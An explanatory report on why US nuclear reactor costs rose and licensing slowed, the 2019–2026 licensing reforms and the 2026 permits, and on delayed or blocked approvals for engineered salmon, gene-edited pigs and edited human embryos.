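In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected that overnight cost leaves out interest, which is a large part of the real cost of a slow project. Leaving it out is reasonable in a study of what it takes to build a reactor, since interest rates vary between countries and decades for reasons unrelated to nuclear power, but misleading as a guide to whether anyone should have ordered one. They agreed that the Three Mile Island accident had raised costs, but pointed out that 40% of American reactor cancellations came before it, when, in their view, the industry already faced rising costs and uncertain demand.

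The figure of 2.8 also overstates the accident's own effect, because costs were already climbing steeply before 1979. Plants begun in 1968–69 took about nine years on average, so most were complete before the accident, yet they cost 70% more than those begun two years earlier. The new rules also did not make every plant slow to build. St. Lucie-2 in Florida, which was under construction in 1979, took six years, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*.

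Much of the cost increase came from falling productivity on building sites. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) studied the cost accounts of one standard type of plant from 1976 to 1987. Supervision, engineering services, temporary buildings and other indirect costs made up 72% of the increase. Over the same period, the amount of concrete workers placed per hour fell by half, and the amount of steel by 40%. Productivity fell far less in the rest of the construction industry. In nuclear construction, it dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980.

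That timing suggests that the response to Three Mile Island was partly responsible. So does a 1988 government database, which lists new safety rules, repeated redesign, rework and low morale as causes of rising indirect costs. But ordinary disorganisation also wasted a lot of time. In interviews, workers said they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials, or for another crew to get out of the way.

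Eash-Gates and colleagues also tried to measure directly regulation's share of the cost increase for one component, the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor. They attributed about 30% of the increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspections interfering with construction. This probably understates regulation's full share, because they put redesign and some new quality-control requirements in a different category. The estimate is also hard to apply to the rest of the plant, since the building accounted for only 3 to 4% of the total cost.

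Regulation was probably not the main problem in the 1960s. Montgomery and Quirk attributed most of the cost increase before 1970 to shortages at factories and building sites and to a regulator short of capacity, and most of the increase afterwards to new requirements. That is plausible, although nobody has reliably estimated the percentage due to new requirements. The requirements, and the disruption when they changed during construction, seem to have added much more to costs than waiting for permits did.

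### France and South Korea

France and South Korea also licensed their reactors but kept building them. After the oil crisis of 1973, the French government announced a large nuclear programme without public or parliamentary debate. A state-owned company developed an American design, by Westinghouse, in three successive series. France now gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. South Korea began with nine imported reactors of three types and then settled on a standard design. A single company designs, builds and runs the country's plants.

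French costs rose with each series, though more slowly than American ones. Koomey and colleagues argue that the French figures used by Lovering and colleagues are too low, because they come from an official audit that left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. Including these raises the overnight cost from €73 billion to €83 billion, and interest during construction would add another €23 billion. South Korea is the only country in the seven-country study where costs fell steadily, but its figures come from the company that built the plants, and nobody has audited them independently.

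Even with those corrections, these countries show that a licence requirement alone doesn't stop a country from building reactors. The American system was unusual in how many groups could change a project after it had started, including the NRC, the courts, state governments, voters and the officials who set electricity prices. American companies also ordered many different plants from several competing manufacturers, so regulators had to review them one at a time.

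Standard designs would not have solved the problem on their own. Eash-Gates and colleagues studied four standard American reactor designs and found that each one cost more as companies built more plants. For three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regulation. France and South Korea had state backing, which made it easier to borrow, and both could start with a design that American companies had already tried. France also had little oil of its own.

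### Falling demand and cancelled orders

The collapse in American orders came too early for Three Mile Island to have caused it. Companies ordered 38 reactors in 1972, 37 in 1973 and 33 in 1974, but only four in 1975 and three in 1976. In those last two years they cancelled 16.

Demand for electricity grew quickly and predictably until oil prices jumped in 1973. Customers then used less than utilities had forecast. Utilities' costs also rose faster than state officials let them raise their prices, so investors became reluctant to lend. In the autumn of 1974, utilities delayed at least 19 reactors for lack of money. At the Harris plant in North Carolina, lower demand forecasts delayed four reactors by an average of 54 months.

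This explains the timing of the collapse better than licensing does. The average permit review fell from 35 months for permits issued in 1972 to 26 months for those issued in 1975. Investors don't seem to have avoided nuclear power in particular, either. New York's utility regulator found that a company's choice between coal and nuclear made no difference to the price of its securities.

Long construction times made falling demand for electricity much more damaging, because companies had to forecast demand so far ahead. In 1973 a coal or oil plant took about six years to build, and a nuclear plant took seven and a half. By 1979, nuclear power cost about as much as coal in many parts of the country, so a modest extra cost or risk could decide which kind of plant a company built.

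Low demand is a less convincing explanation for the 1980s, when companies still needed some new power stations but proposed no new reactors. By then the plants under construction were far over budget, and real interest rates were high. Low demand probably started the collapse, and high costs prevented a recovery.

### What arrived instead

American nuclear output more than doubled by 1990 as plants already under construction came into service, and it has been roughly flat since 2006, according to AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*. Most other electricity came from fossil fuels. In 2010 coal still provided 45% of the American total and natural gas 24%.

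According to *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020), several leading environmentalists of the 1970s who opposed nuclear power preferred coal as a "bridge fuel" until something cleaner was ready. The study also found that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with stronger environmental politics, but coal plants did not.

Coal kills many more people than nuclear power does, mainly through air pollution. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger estimated that the United States could prevent about 20,000 deaths a year by moving 20% of its electricity from coal to nuclear power, or about 2,000 by moving the same amount from gas. That share is about 800 terawatt-hours a year, and he used average death rates per terawatt-hour of 25 for coal, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power.

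The coal figure is probably too high for the United States. The National Research Council estimated that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra deaths a year, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*. This is nearly the reverse of the change Heninger considered, because existing reactors also supply about 20% of American electricity. Heninger's estimate also depends on how many reactors companies would have built under different rules. Demand was so weak in the late 1970s that they might not have built enough to supply another 20%.

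The economists Makarin, Qian and Wang produced a much larger estimate by comparing the reactors countries built after the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, with the number expected from the earlier trend. According to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, they estimated that Chernobyl reduced the number of nuclear plants worldwide by 389, almost entirely in democracies, and that the resulting air pollution took more than 800,000 years of life for each plant not built. Democracies lost a total of 318 million years of life, including 141 million in the United States.

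The American figure is hard to attribute to Chernobyl. At 800,000 years per plant, it implies about 175 missing American plants, but orders had collapsed eleven years before the explosion, and no reactor whose construction began between 1978 and 2013 has entered service in the United States. The number of new plants would have fallen in the late 1980s anyway, as companies finished the last of the old orders, though Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) reads the data as showing that Chernobyl ended American construction. The estimate is better evidence of the harm caused by not building the reactors than of the reason they weren't built.

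An earlier version of the paper, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, also reports that the slowdown was greater in democracies with large reserves of fossil fuels, and that countries that stopped building new reactors kept older, less safe ones running for longer.

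## US reactor licensing since 1989 and the overhaul of 2025 and 2026

The United States has loosened reactor licensing twice since orders collapsed in the 1970s. In 1989 the NRC created a single licence that settles most safety questions before construction begins, and over the next 35 years one company used it to finish two reactors. The second round began with a law in 2019 and sped up after an executive order in 2025. Permits now come much faster, but few if any of the new plants will be running before 2030.

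### One licence instead of two

The NRC designed the 1989 procedure, Part 52 of its rules, to prevent a finished power station from standing idle while regulators decided whether it could run. A manufacturer can ask the NRC to certify a reactor design, which any number of buyers can then use. An electricity company can get a permit for a site in advance. It then applies for a combined licence to build and operate the plant, and the NRC reviews only what the design certificate and site permit leave open. The licence lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant has to pass. In 1992 Congress wrote the combined licence into law, so that opponents could not reopen settled questions when the plant was ready to start.

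Nobody applied for the new licence for 18 years. Gas was cheap for much of that time, and many utilities had spare capacity. Companies began applying in 2007, after gas prices had risen and Congress had offered tax credits and loan guarantees for new reactors. The licence alone had not brought investors back, though those who remembered the 1980s might not have returned without it.

### Vogtle

The only reactors completed under Part 52 are units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They are the first US reactors built to Westinghouse's AP1000 design. The dates below come from the Energy Information Administration, NS Energy and S&P Global (2024).

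| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Application for a site permit | August 2006 |
| Application for the combined licence | March 2008 |
| Site permit, and permission to start limited work | August 2009 |
| NRC certifies the AP1000 | December 2011 |
| Combined licence | February 2012 |
| First nuclear concrete | March 2013 |
| Unit 3 in service | July 2023 |
| Unit 4 in service | April 2024 |

The licence review took just under four years, or five and a half counting from the application for the site permit. Construction then took more than eleven years. The end of the process worked as the NRC had intended. On 20 July 2023 Georgia Power announced that it had submitted the documents for all 364 checks on unit 4, and the NRC published its finding eight days later.

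Vogtle's owners expected to finish by 2017 for about $14 billion, according to Inside Climate News' *Two Years After Completion, Plant Vogtle Still Looms Over the Nuclear Debate*. Fortune (2023) put their costs at $31 billion. Toshiba, Westinghouse's parent company, had paid the owners another $3.7 billion to get out of a promise to build the reactors at a fixed price, which brings the total to almost $35 billion. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017 after making much the same mistake as the manufacturers of the 1960s.

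Most of the overrun came from problems unrelated to the licence. A Department of Energy study, summarised by the Center on Global Energy Policy, lists an incomplete design and a construction schedule without enough detail among the causes. Reuters Events' *Vogtle's troubles bring US nuclear challenge into focus* reports that factory-built sections arrived late, unfinished or both, and that at times 40 to 80% of the components failed their tests. About 30,000 of the workers had never built a nuclear plant. A certified design can be incomplete because certification covers only what the NRC needs to judge safety, and a builder needs thousands more drawings.

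The rules did make some of these problems worse. In 2012 NRC inspectors found that steel bars in the foundations didn't match the approved design, and the company needed an amendment to its licence before it could pour the concrete. Quality rules from the 1960s also require records for every weld and cable. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again? Part 2*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. cites an NRC staff estimate that these rules add 15 to 25% to construction costs, which would be roughly $5 billion to $7 billion at Vogtle. But the original $14 billion estimate was also for a plant built under those rules, so they can explain part of the overrun only if they made ordinary mistakes more expensive to correct, which they probably did.

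Pielke also argues that each extra year of review before construction adds about $700 million to the cost of a $10 billion plant. That figure is far too high because it includes 7% interest on the whole $10 billion, most of which the company has not yet borrowed. If the company has spent $100 million on fees and engineering by then, a year's delay costs about $7 million in interest.

The owners of two half-built AP1000s in South Carolina abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. The regulator granted three other utilities combined licences for AP1000s, but the companies decided not to build the reactors.

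### Rules written for water-cooled reactors

The NRC's older rulebook, Part 50, dates from 1956 and developed around light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel. All commercial reactors now running in the United States are of this type. Newer designs often use helium, liquid sodium or molten salt instead. A company with such a design had to request and justify an exemption from each water-cooling requirement that made no sense for its reactor. In 2023 the NRC estimated that a rulebook suited to any reactor would save a single applicant and the agency between $53.6 million and $68.2 million, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026).

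The usual example of an expensive review is NuScale's small reactor, although it too is a light-water design. NuScale applied for certification at the end of 2016 and received it in January 2023. The company said it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours on the application. NRC staff finished their safety review in August 2020, and most of the remaining time went on turning the certificate into a federal regulation, as Part 52 requires. The reactor's size and layout caused NuScale's difficulty with the rules. For example, the company wanted to run 12 small reactors from one control room, which the staffing rules didn't provide for.

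The $500 million is an upper limit on what licensing cost NuScale, because it includes engineering and tests that any careful company would have done. By the time the certificate arrived, NuScale had enlarged the reactor from 50 to 77 megawatts and needed a new approval, which the NRC gave in May 2025 after less than two years. NuScale had already lost its first customer, a group of utilities based in Utah, which cancelled its order in November 2023 after the expected price of the electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour and too few towns signed up to buy it.

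Light-water reactors were ahead before detailed rules could favour them. In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan traced their lead to the US Navy, which wanted a compact reactor for submarines and chose water cooling. Westinghouse built the first submarine reactor, then used the same type for Shippingport, the first full-scale American nuclear power station, which opened in 1957. In the 1960s manufacturers sold light-water plants at fixed prices. Each order gave them more experience with the technology, and no other design attracted enough customers to catch up.

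The timing supports Cowan. The Atomic Energy Commission adopted its general design criteria for power reactors only in 1971, after utilities had ordered dozens of light-water plants. In 1968 it had also issued a permit for an alternative, Fort St. Vrain, a helium-cooled plant in Colorado that broke down so often that its owner closed it after ten years. France had its own regulators and started with gas-cooled reactors, but still switched to light water around 1970. Licensing probably was not why light water won, but it added tens of millions of dollars to the cost of each later alternative and so helped keep light water dominant.

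### What Congress, the president and the NRC changed

| Date | Measure | Main effect on reactor licensing |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act | NRC must write rules for any type of reactor by the end of 2027 |
| 2024 | ADVANCE Act | Lower fees for some applicants, and a duty to consider nuclear power's benefits |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14300 | Decisions within 18 months, and a revision of all NRC rules |
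| March 2026 | Part 53 | An optional rulebook for any type of reactor |
| October 2026 | Two final rules | Faster hearings, and use of test data from government-authorised reactors |
| Proposed | Part 57 | Rapid licensing of many small, similar reactors |

The NRC has to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Pielke puts the fees for a combined licence at $50 million to $100 million and the average review at six years. The ADVANCE Act reduced some fees but left the fee-based funding system in place.

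President Trump's order gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide whether an existing one could keep running. It also told the agency to limit the design changes it can demand during construction. This could matter more than the deadlines, since changes to half-built plants did much more damage in the 1970s and 1980s than waiting for permits. But Congress has not put the new limits into law, so a later president could remove them. Investors have to consider that risk, because a plant that takes ten years to build will span at least two presidential elections.

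Part 53 replaces many detailed design requirements with safety goals. The applicant estimates how likely various accidents are and how much harm they would do, and shows that its design keeps the risk low enough. In return for this flexibility, the owner must keep the analysis up to date for the life of the plant, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Companies had called earlier drafts unusable. Jeremy Bowen, an NRC official, expects reviews under the final version to take 18 months or less and applications to cost at most half as much as before.

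The NRC has also changed its public hearings, which often took years. Hearings will now start during the staff's technical review. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that the agency wants to finish most of them in about a year.

The NRC (2026) reported that it had completed five of the overhaul's 27 planned rules by May 2026. The executive order called for the whole revision to be finished by the end of the year, but the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in an interview that he expected it to continue well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

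### The permits of 2026

Reviews have become much faster. TerraPower received the first permit in decades for a commercial advanced reactor, a sodium-cooled plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming. In September the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, received a permit for a small light-water reactor at Clinch River after 14 months, according to the NRC (2026). In November the chemical company Dow received one for Long Mott, a Texas plant with four helium-cooled reactors, after 18 months. These times are close to the 14-month average before the Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971, and well below the 33 to 40 months that reviews took after it.

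Part 53 can't have caused the improvement, because all three companies had applied before the NRC issued it. X-energy, which designed the Long Mott reactors, credited the NRC's efficient work and the reforms Congress had ordered over the previous six years. Two of the three designs aren't cooled by water, so the old rules were evidently less of an obstacle than their critics had thought, at least when the agency was determined to meet a deadline.

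All three companies also used the two-step procedure that Part 52 was supposed to improve on. This may make sense for a design that nobody has built, since the company can finish the engineering after it gets the construction permit, but it brings back the old risk that a company will finish a plant and not have permission to run it.

A construction permit doesn't oblige its holder to build, and according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026), Dow will consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, with the plant starting up in the early 2030s. Still, Long Mott shows how a licensing decision can open a new market. Its fuel particles have a coating that holds in radioactive material at very high temperatures, so the companies expect to need an emergency planning zone of only 400 metres, compared with ten miles for a conventional reactor.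 That would allow the reactors to stand beside a chemical works and supply it with steam.

### Reactors that don't need an NRC licence

The Department of Energy and the defence department, now called the Department of War, can authorise some reactors themselves, mainly for research, demonstrations and national security. In 2025 the energy department selected 11 projects for a pilot programme under this power. Trump wanted at least three of them to reach criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026.

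Four US microreactors reached criticality by the 4 July 2026 deadline. Antares Nuclear was first, in early June, followed by Valar Atomics and Deployable Energy. Aalo Atomics reached criticality at 12:20 a.m. on 4 July, less than eight months after breaking ground, as World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026) reports.

The Department of Energy (2026) called Aalo's test a "zero-power" demonstration. The reactor produced almost no heat, so the test confirmed that the fuel and controls worked but revealed little about cooling or the cost of electricity. Aalo plans to generate its first power in 2027, from a second reactor.

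Still, the pilot suggests that licensing matters much more for very small reactors than for large ones. Vogtle's four-year review took up about a quarter of the time between its licence application and its completion. If a company can build a small reactor in eight months, even an 18-month review would take more than twice as long as construction.

A company that wants to sell reactors commercially will normally still need the NRC's approval. Under one of the October rules, an applicant can submit test results from a reactor that either department authorised. The applicant must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how the commercial plant differs from the one it tested, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). This arrangement could work as staged approval, with a small and relatively safe reactor providing evidence for a bigger one. It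 also gives some licensing power back to a department that promotes nuclear energy, even though Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission partly because it did both.

### Fuel, money and customers

TerraPower's longest known delay came from its fuel supply. The Kemmerer reactor needs uranium enriched well beyond the level ordinary reactors use, and the only commercial supplier was Russian. After Russia invaded Ukraine, TerraPower postponed the plant by at least two years. That was longer than the review of either Clinch River or Long Mott, and it happened before TerraPower had applied for a permit. The NRC has since licensed the first commercial factory for the coated fuel that Long Mott would use, but the factory still has to produce enough of it.

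Cost is a bigger problem. By Pielke's figures, Vogtle cost about $15,700 per kilowatt, while new gas plants averaged $898 in 2023. Gas plants spend much more on fuel, but they can be running within two or three years. Tim Echols, a Georgia utility regulator, said he would vote for another reactor only with "a federal backstop against overruns", according to S&P Global (2024). The Trump administration plans to lend $17.5 billion to support ten large reactors (Patteson, 2026, *Nuclear developers hit Trump's July 4 deadline*), which is enough to build one at Vogtle's cost per kilowatt.

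The next AP1000s should be cheaper, since the design is now complete and some workers and suppliers have already built it. The Department of Energy's *Advanced Nuclear Pathways to Commercial Liftoff* (2024) reported that utilities valued this experience. But American reactors in the 1970s and 1980s often got more expensive as companies repeated a design, so the saving may not be large.

Data centres have made customers easier to find, and the energy department linked their growth to renewed interest in the AP1000. But Martucci (2026), in *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table*, reported that still only a handful of reactors were under construction in September 2026. It is too early to judge the reforms by that number, because a company that decided to build in response to Part 53 could hardly have started yet. Part 52 is more informative. It removed a real risk, but companies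 applied for licences only when gas was expensive and subsidies were available, and most of those that got licences didn't build.

### Is the regulator now too weak, or still badly organised?

Guerra and Khlaaf, two safety specialists writing for the AI Now Institute in November 2025, argued that the push for faster licensing was dangerous and unlikely to achieve its aim. AI companies wanted 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028, while a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop. Only five small modular reactors were operating worldwide. Guerra and Khlaaf argued that faster licensing could not close that gap but could pressure regulators to approve designs they did not understand.

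Guerra and Khlaaf were especially worried about radiation limits. Regulators have long assumed that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, with no completely safe level, and that operators should therefore keep doses as low as they reasonably can. The executive order directed the NRC to reconsider both principles. Guerra and Khlaaf objected that nobody had a well-tested alternative. The NRC says its new requirements would be clearer and would keep doses well below levels with known health effects. Clearer limits might save money, but if the old assumption is right, doses below those levels still cause some cancers.

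Guerra and Khlaaf also criticised proposals to draft licence applications with AI language models. A company writes a safety case partly to work out why its plant is safe, and it may learn much less if a model writes the document. This is a good objection to automating the analysis, but a less persuasive one to using a model to search old documents or format tables.

The NRC's independence has clearly diminished. It must now send rule changes to the White House for approval, and in June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, concluded that the president's orders had compromised the agency's independence. Nieh rejected this and told Murphy, "we will not issue a decision if it’s not safe". The 2026 permits don't show whether that is true, because none of the three plants is operating. The FDA's record is a reason for concern,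 because drugs it approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later.

The Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC's Problem Isn't Caution. It's Architecture* instead blames the agency's structure. The NRC has five commissioners at full strength and needs three to take part in a decision, so when only three are in office, any one of them can block a decision by not voting. Commissioners have taken much longer to vote since about 2016, even when the staff had finished their analysis. The institute also argues that for decades the NRC considered only whether a reactor was safe enough, not whether a small gain in safety was worth its cost to the public. Even after the ADVANCE Act, the agency's lawyers maintained that it could not consider benefits, and the commissioners had to vote to change its mission statement.

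The institute would keep a minimum safety standard for every plant and have commissioners openly weigh costs and benefits only among the options that meet it. This is more careful than telling the NRC to accept more risk. But the commission approved three advanced reactors in 2026 without this change, so its existing structure can't have made approval impossible. The president's willingness to dismiss commissioners may have made them less inclined to withhold votes. If so, the delays could return under a president who cares less about nuclear power.

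### Lighter rules for fusion

Fusion machines release energy by joining light atoms. They can't have a runaway chain reaction and don't produce the spent fuel that makes a conventional reactor dangerous after shutdown. Their main hazards are tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and parts that become radioactive in use. In 2023 the NRC's commissioners therefore decided to regulate them much as they regulate particle accelerators and radioactive materials in hospitals. A developer needs a materials licence, which most states can issue, and doesn't need a reactor construction permit or the hearing that comes with it. The NRC has since proposed detailed rules on this basis.

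Unlike the reactor rules of 1971, the fusion rules are being written before any company has a working power plant to protect. They could affect the order in which new energy technologies arrive, because advanced fission reactors still need a review of up to 18 months for a construction permit and another for an operating licence. Fusion would overtake advanced fission only if it were no more than a few years behind. Helion, an American company, has started building a fusion plant for Microsoft and aims to supply power in 2028. Guerra and Khlaaf consider that date optimistic.

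## Engineered salmon and edited human embryos: approval long delayed or refused

Unlike the fusion companies, AquaBounty, a small Massachusetts company, had a product before there were rules for it. It began applying to sell a fast-growing salmon in 1995, 14 years before the FDA settled how to regulate engineered animals. Americans could first buy the fish in 2021, and the company stopped producing it in 2024. Edited human embryos face a stricter barrier. Since December 2015, Congress has barred the FDA from accepting an application to test them in a pregnancy.

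### The salmon's 32 years

Scientists at Memorial University of Newfoundland made the first of these fish in 1989 by giving Atlantic salmon a growth-hormone gene from the Chinook salmon and a genetic switch from another fish, the ocean pout. According to GEN, a biotechnology news site, the AquAdvantage salmon reaches market size twice as fast as other farmed Atlantic salmon, on about 10% less food.

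The FDA regulates a genetically engineered animal as if it contained a veterinary drug. The law defines a drug to include anything meant to affect the structure or function of an animal's body, and Bovine Veterinarian's *FDA Opens the Dam for GE Salmon* explains that the agency applies this definition to the inserted DNA. AquaBounty therefore had to show that the DNA worked without harming the fish, and that the fish was safe to eat. The early dates below come from Genetic Literacy Project's *AquaBounty salmon backgrounder* (2012) and the trade publication IntraFish.

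| Period | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 to 1995 | Development, and first talks with the FDA | 6 years |
| 1995 to September 2010 | The company runs studies while the FDA works out its rules | 15 years |
| September 2010 to November 2015 | The FDA's outside advisers meet, and the agency later approves the fish | 5 years |
| November 2015 to March 2019 | Congress blocks sales | 3 years |
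| March 2019 to mid-2021 | The company imports eggs, raises fish in Indiana and starts selling them | 2 years |
| Mid-2021 to December 2024 | Small-scale sales, then closure | 3½ years |

The FDA's delay is clearest in the five years after September 2010. By then its preliminary analysis had found the fish safe to eat. The agency still had to finish an environmental assessment, but the fish were all to be sterile females kept in land-based tanks at two sites, so five years is hard to justify. Responsibility for the 15 years before that is harder to assign. Reason's *FDA Finally Approves Genetically Enhanced Salmon* blames officials who "dawdled for years", but the company was small and had little money, so it may also have run its studies slowly.

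An engineered fish that needed no licence reached customers much sooner. The GloFish, a zebrafish that glows because of an added gene, dates from 1999, and American pet shops were selling it by early 2004. The FDA chose not to regulate it because nobody eats zebrafish and the agency saw no extra threat to the environment. An aquarium fish raises fewer questions than food, but licensing very probably changed which fish reached customers first, because the salmon had a ten-year start and arrived 17 years after the GloFish.

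Congress caused the next delay a month after the approval, when it put a provision in the FDA's budget that blocked the salmon until the agency published labelling guidelines. Lisa Murkowski, a senator from Alaska, where wild salmon is a major industry, had pushed for the provision. The FDA approved a farm in Indiana in 2018, but AquaBounty couldn't import eggs to stock it until the agency lifted the block the following year. The company sold its first few tonnes in Canada in 2017, so the block may have delayed American sales by as much as four years.

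Lawsuits took less time. Environmental and fishing groups sued the FDA in 2016, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that the agency had not properly considered what would happen if the fish escaped. The judge left the approval in force, and sales began the next year.

### Why the salmon failed

Many buyers had decided against AquaBounty's fish before the company could sell it. Norwegian salmon farmers had backed a Greenpeace campaign against it in 2001. Mongabay's *Campaigners celebrate as firm making first-ever GMO fish ceases operations* (2024) describes the opposition as firmly established before the approval. *Dead in the water* (2025), in the Non-GMO Report, which opposes engineered food, attributes the failure largely to rejection by the biggest food retailers and caterers.

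The long review may have contributed to that rejection. In UC Davis' *Fishy business* (2016), the animal geneticist Alison Van Eenennaam suggested that compulsory approval might have convinced consumers that the fish was riskier than ordinary fast-growing salmon. Official approval evidently didn't reassure enough people in this case, though supporters of licensing usually expect it to.

But the company's business was also weak. Its licence required land-based tanks, which cost far more than the sea cages most salmon farmers use. Competitors that raised ordinary salmon on land were losing money too. In 2023 AquaBounty stopped building a large farm in Ohio after the estimated cost rose sharply. It sold the Indiana farm at a loss in July 2024, according to Friends of the Earth's *Aquabounty Shutters GE Salmon Facility*. That December, AquaBounty (2024) announced it would close its last hatchery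 and cull the remaining fish. Agri-Pulse's *GE salmon company AquaBounty shuts down operations* reports that it no longer had enough cash to continue.

Approval in 2000 would have given opponents less time to organise and left the company with more money. The company would still have needed the expensive tanks, so faster licensing might only have made it fail earlier.

### The virus-resistant pig

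In April 2025 the FDA approved a pig that can't catch porcine reproductive and respiratory syndrome (PRRS), a viral disease that causes fever and premature births. The Pig Site's *FDA approves gene-edited pigs resistant to costly swine disease* (2025) cites an estimate that the disease cost American producers $1.2 billion a year in lost production from 2016 to 2020. The virus enters a pig's cells by attaching to part of a protein called CD163. The University of Edinburgh's *Engineering PRRS resistant pigs* reports that researchers edited out that part and that the pigs were completely resistant and otherwise healthy.

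Researchers at the University of Missouri had reported the first resistant pigs in December 2015, so the pig took less than ten years to go from the laboratory to approval, compared with 26 for the salmon. One reason is that the FDA now had rules to apply. The pig was also an easier case, because the edit removes a piece of the animal's DNA and adds none from another species, and farm pigs are easier to contain than fish. Its developer, Genus, is a large breeding company with far more money than AquaBounty. The FDA has been more lenient with some edits, and in 2022 it let a company market heat-tolerant cattle without a full approval because their edit copies a mutation that already occurs naturally in cattle.

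Even so, the FDA's approval did not put the pork on sale. ISAAA's *Gene-Edited PRRS-Resistant Pigs Get US FDA Approval* (2025) reports that Genus was still working with regulators in Mexico, Canada, Japan and China. American farmers export a lot of pork, and few would want to raise a pig that their main foreign customers might reject, so the launch can be held up until the slowest regulator in an important market approves it.

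### Animals nobody tried to sell

Van Eenennaam wrote in 2016 that no small company or university could afford to seek approval for an engineered animal because the time and cost were so unpredictable. Economists tried to measure this deterrent effect for drugs after 1962, but the evidence for animals is mostly testimony from frustrated researchers. Regulators have only ever approved a handful of engineered animals, too few for a before-and-after count.

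The figures for crops are better. In 2011 the consultancy Phillips McDougall surveyed large seed companies for their trade association and put the average cost of bringing a new engineered trait to market at $136 million, including about $35 million for regulatory work. A company can recover $35 million from maize or soybeans, which cover tens of millions of acres, but hardly from lettuce. The companies have concentrated on a few huge crops. Licensing probably contributed to that, although the other $101 million would also have encouraged it.

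### A budget clause that works as a ban

The spending law that blocked the salmon in December 2015 also contained the clause on human embryos. No federal statute explicitly bans starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but a clinic needs an investigational new drug application (IND) to do so, and the clause stops the FDA from accepting one.

The wording matters because a trial can begin if the FDA doesn't object within 30 days. *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing* (Reardon, 2015) describes the House's first draft, which would have forbidden the agency to spend money evaluating such work. The FDA might then have been unable to object in time. The final clause prevents this by treating the application as never received, so the 30 days never start.

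The Brown Daily Herald's *Ban on 'mitochondrial replacement' dooms children, experts say* (2018) reports that the clause had no known sponsor and no public debate, though it is now named after Representative Robert Aderholt. It expires with each year's budget, and Congress has kept renewing it. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *What Rider?*, a House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, and the full committee restored it about two weeks later with support from both parties. By then, more than 40 other countries had openly banned the practice.

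The House renewed the clause again in the 2027 budget bill it passed on 4 June 2026 (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its own version of that bill in November. In early December, Congress had still not agreed on a final text, and the government was running on temporary funding due to expire on 11 December (Stand Up for Science Foundation, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*). Temporary funding normally keeps the previous year's conditions, so the ban continues for now.

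### The case against edited pregnancies

The scientific objection is that nobody can check an edited embryo properly. CRISPR, the most widely used editing tool, cuts DNA at a chosen place and relies on the cell to repair it. The cell may repair the cut wrongly, and the tool may cut elsewhere. CRISPR often edits only some of an embryo's cells. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and those may show no errors while others carry them. In 2020 the American national academies and Britain's Royal Society found it "difficult to envision" a test that would solve this, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026).

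Newer tools reduce the first problem. In June 2026 scientists at Columbia University reported editing human embryos without causing chromosomal abnormalities. They used base editing, which changes DNA without cutting through both strands. *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies* (Brown, 2026) describes edits to genes that affect cholesterol and blood. The absence of chromosomal abnormalities doesn't by itself show that every cell received the same edit.

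Staged approval is also hard to apply to embryo editing. A phase 1 drug trial can start with a low dose in an adult volunteer and stop if something goes wrong. The first person born from an edited embryo would carry the change for life, could not have consented to it, and might pass it on. Some effects might not appear for decades.

The medical benefit in the United States is small compared with these risks. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and use a healthy one. If every embryo would inherit the disease, as when both parents have sickle cell disease, editing is the only way for a couple to have a healthy child who is genetically their own. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen American births a year fit this description. Such cases are more common elsewhere, with perhaps thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa. Paula Amato,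 a fertility specialist who advises one of the new companies, would eventually extend editing to older women who produce only one or two embryos, if it proved safe.

Many critics are more worried about enhancement. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects parents to edit for social advantage and thinks others would then feel obliged to follow. The fear is reasonable, since at least one of the companies has advertised intelligence as a goal. But intelligence depends on very many genes, so editing for it would be much harder than preventing a single-gene disease.

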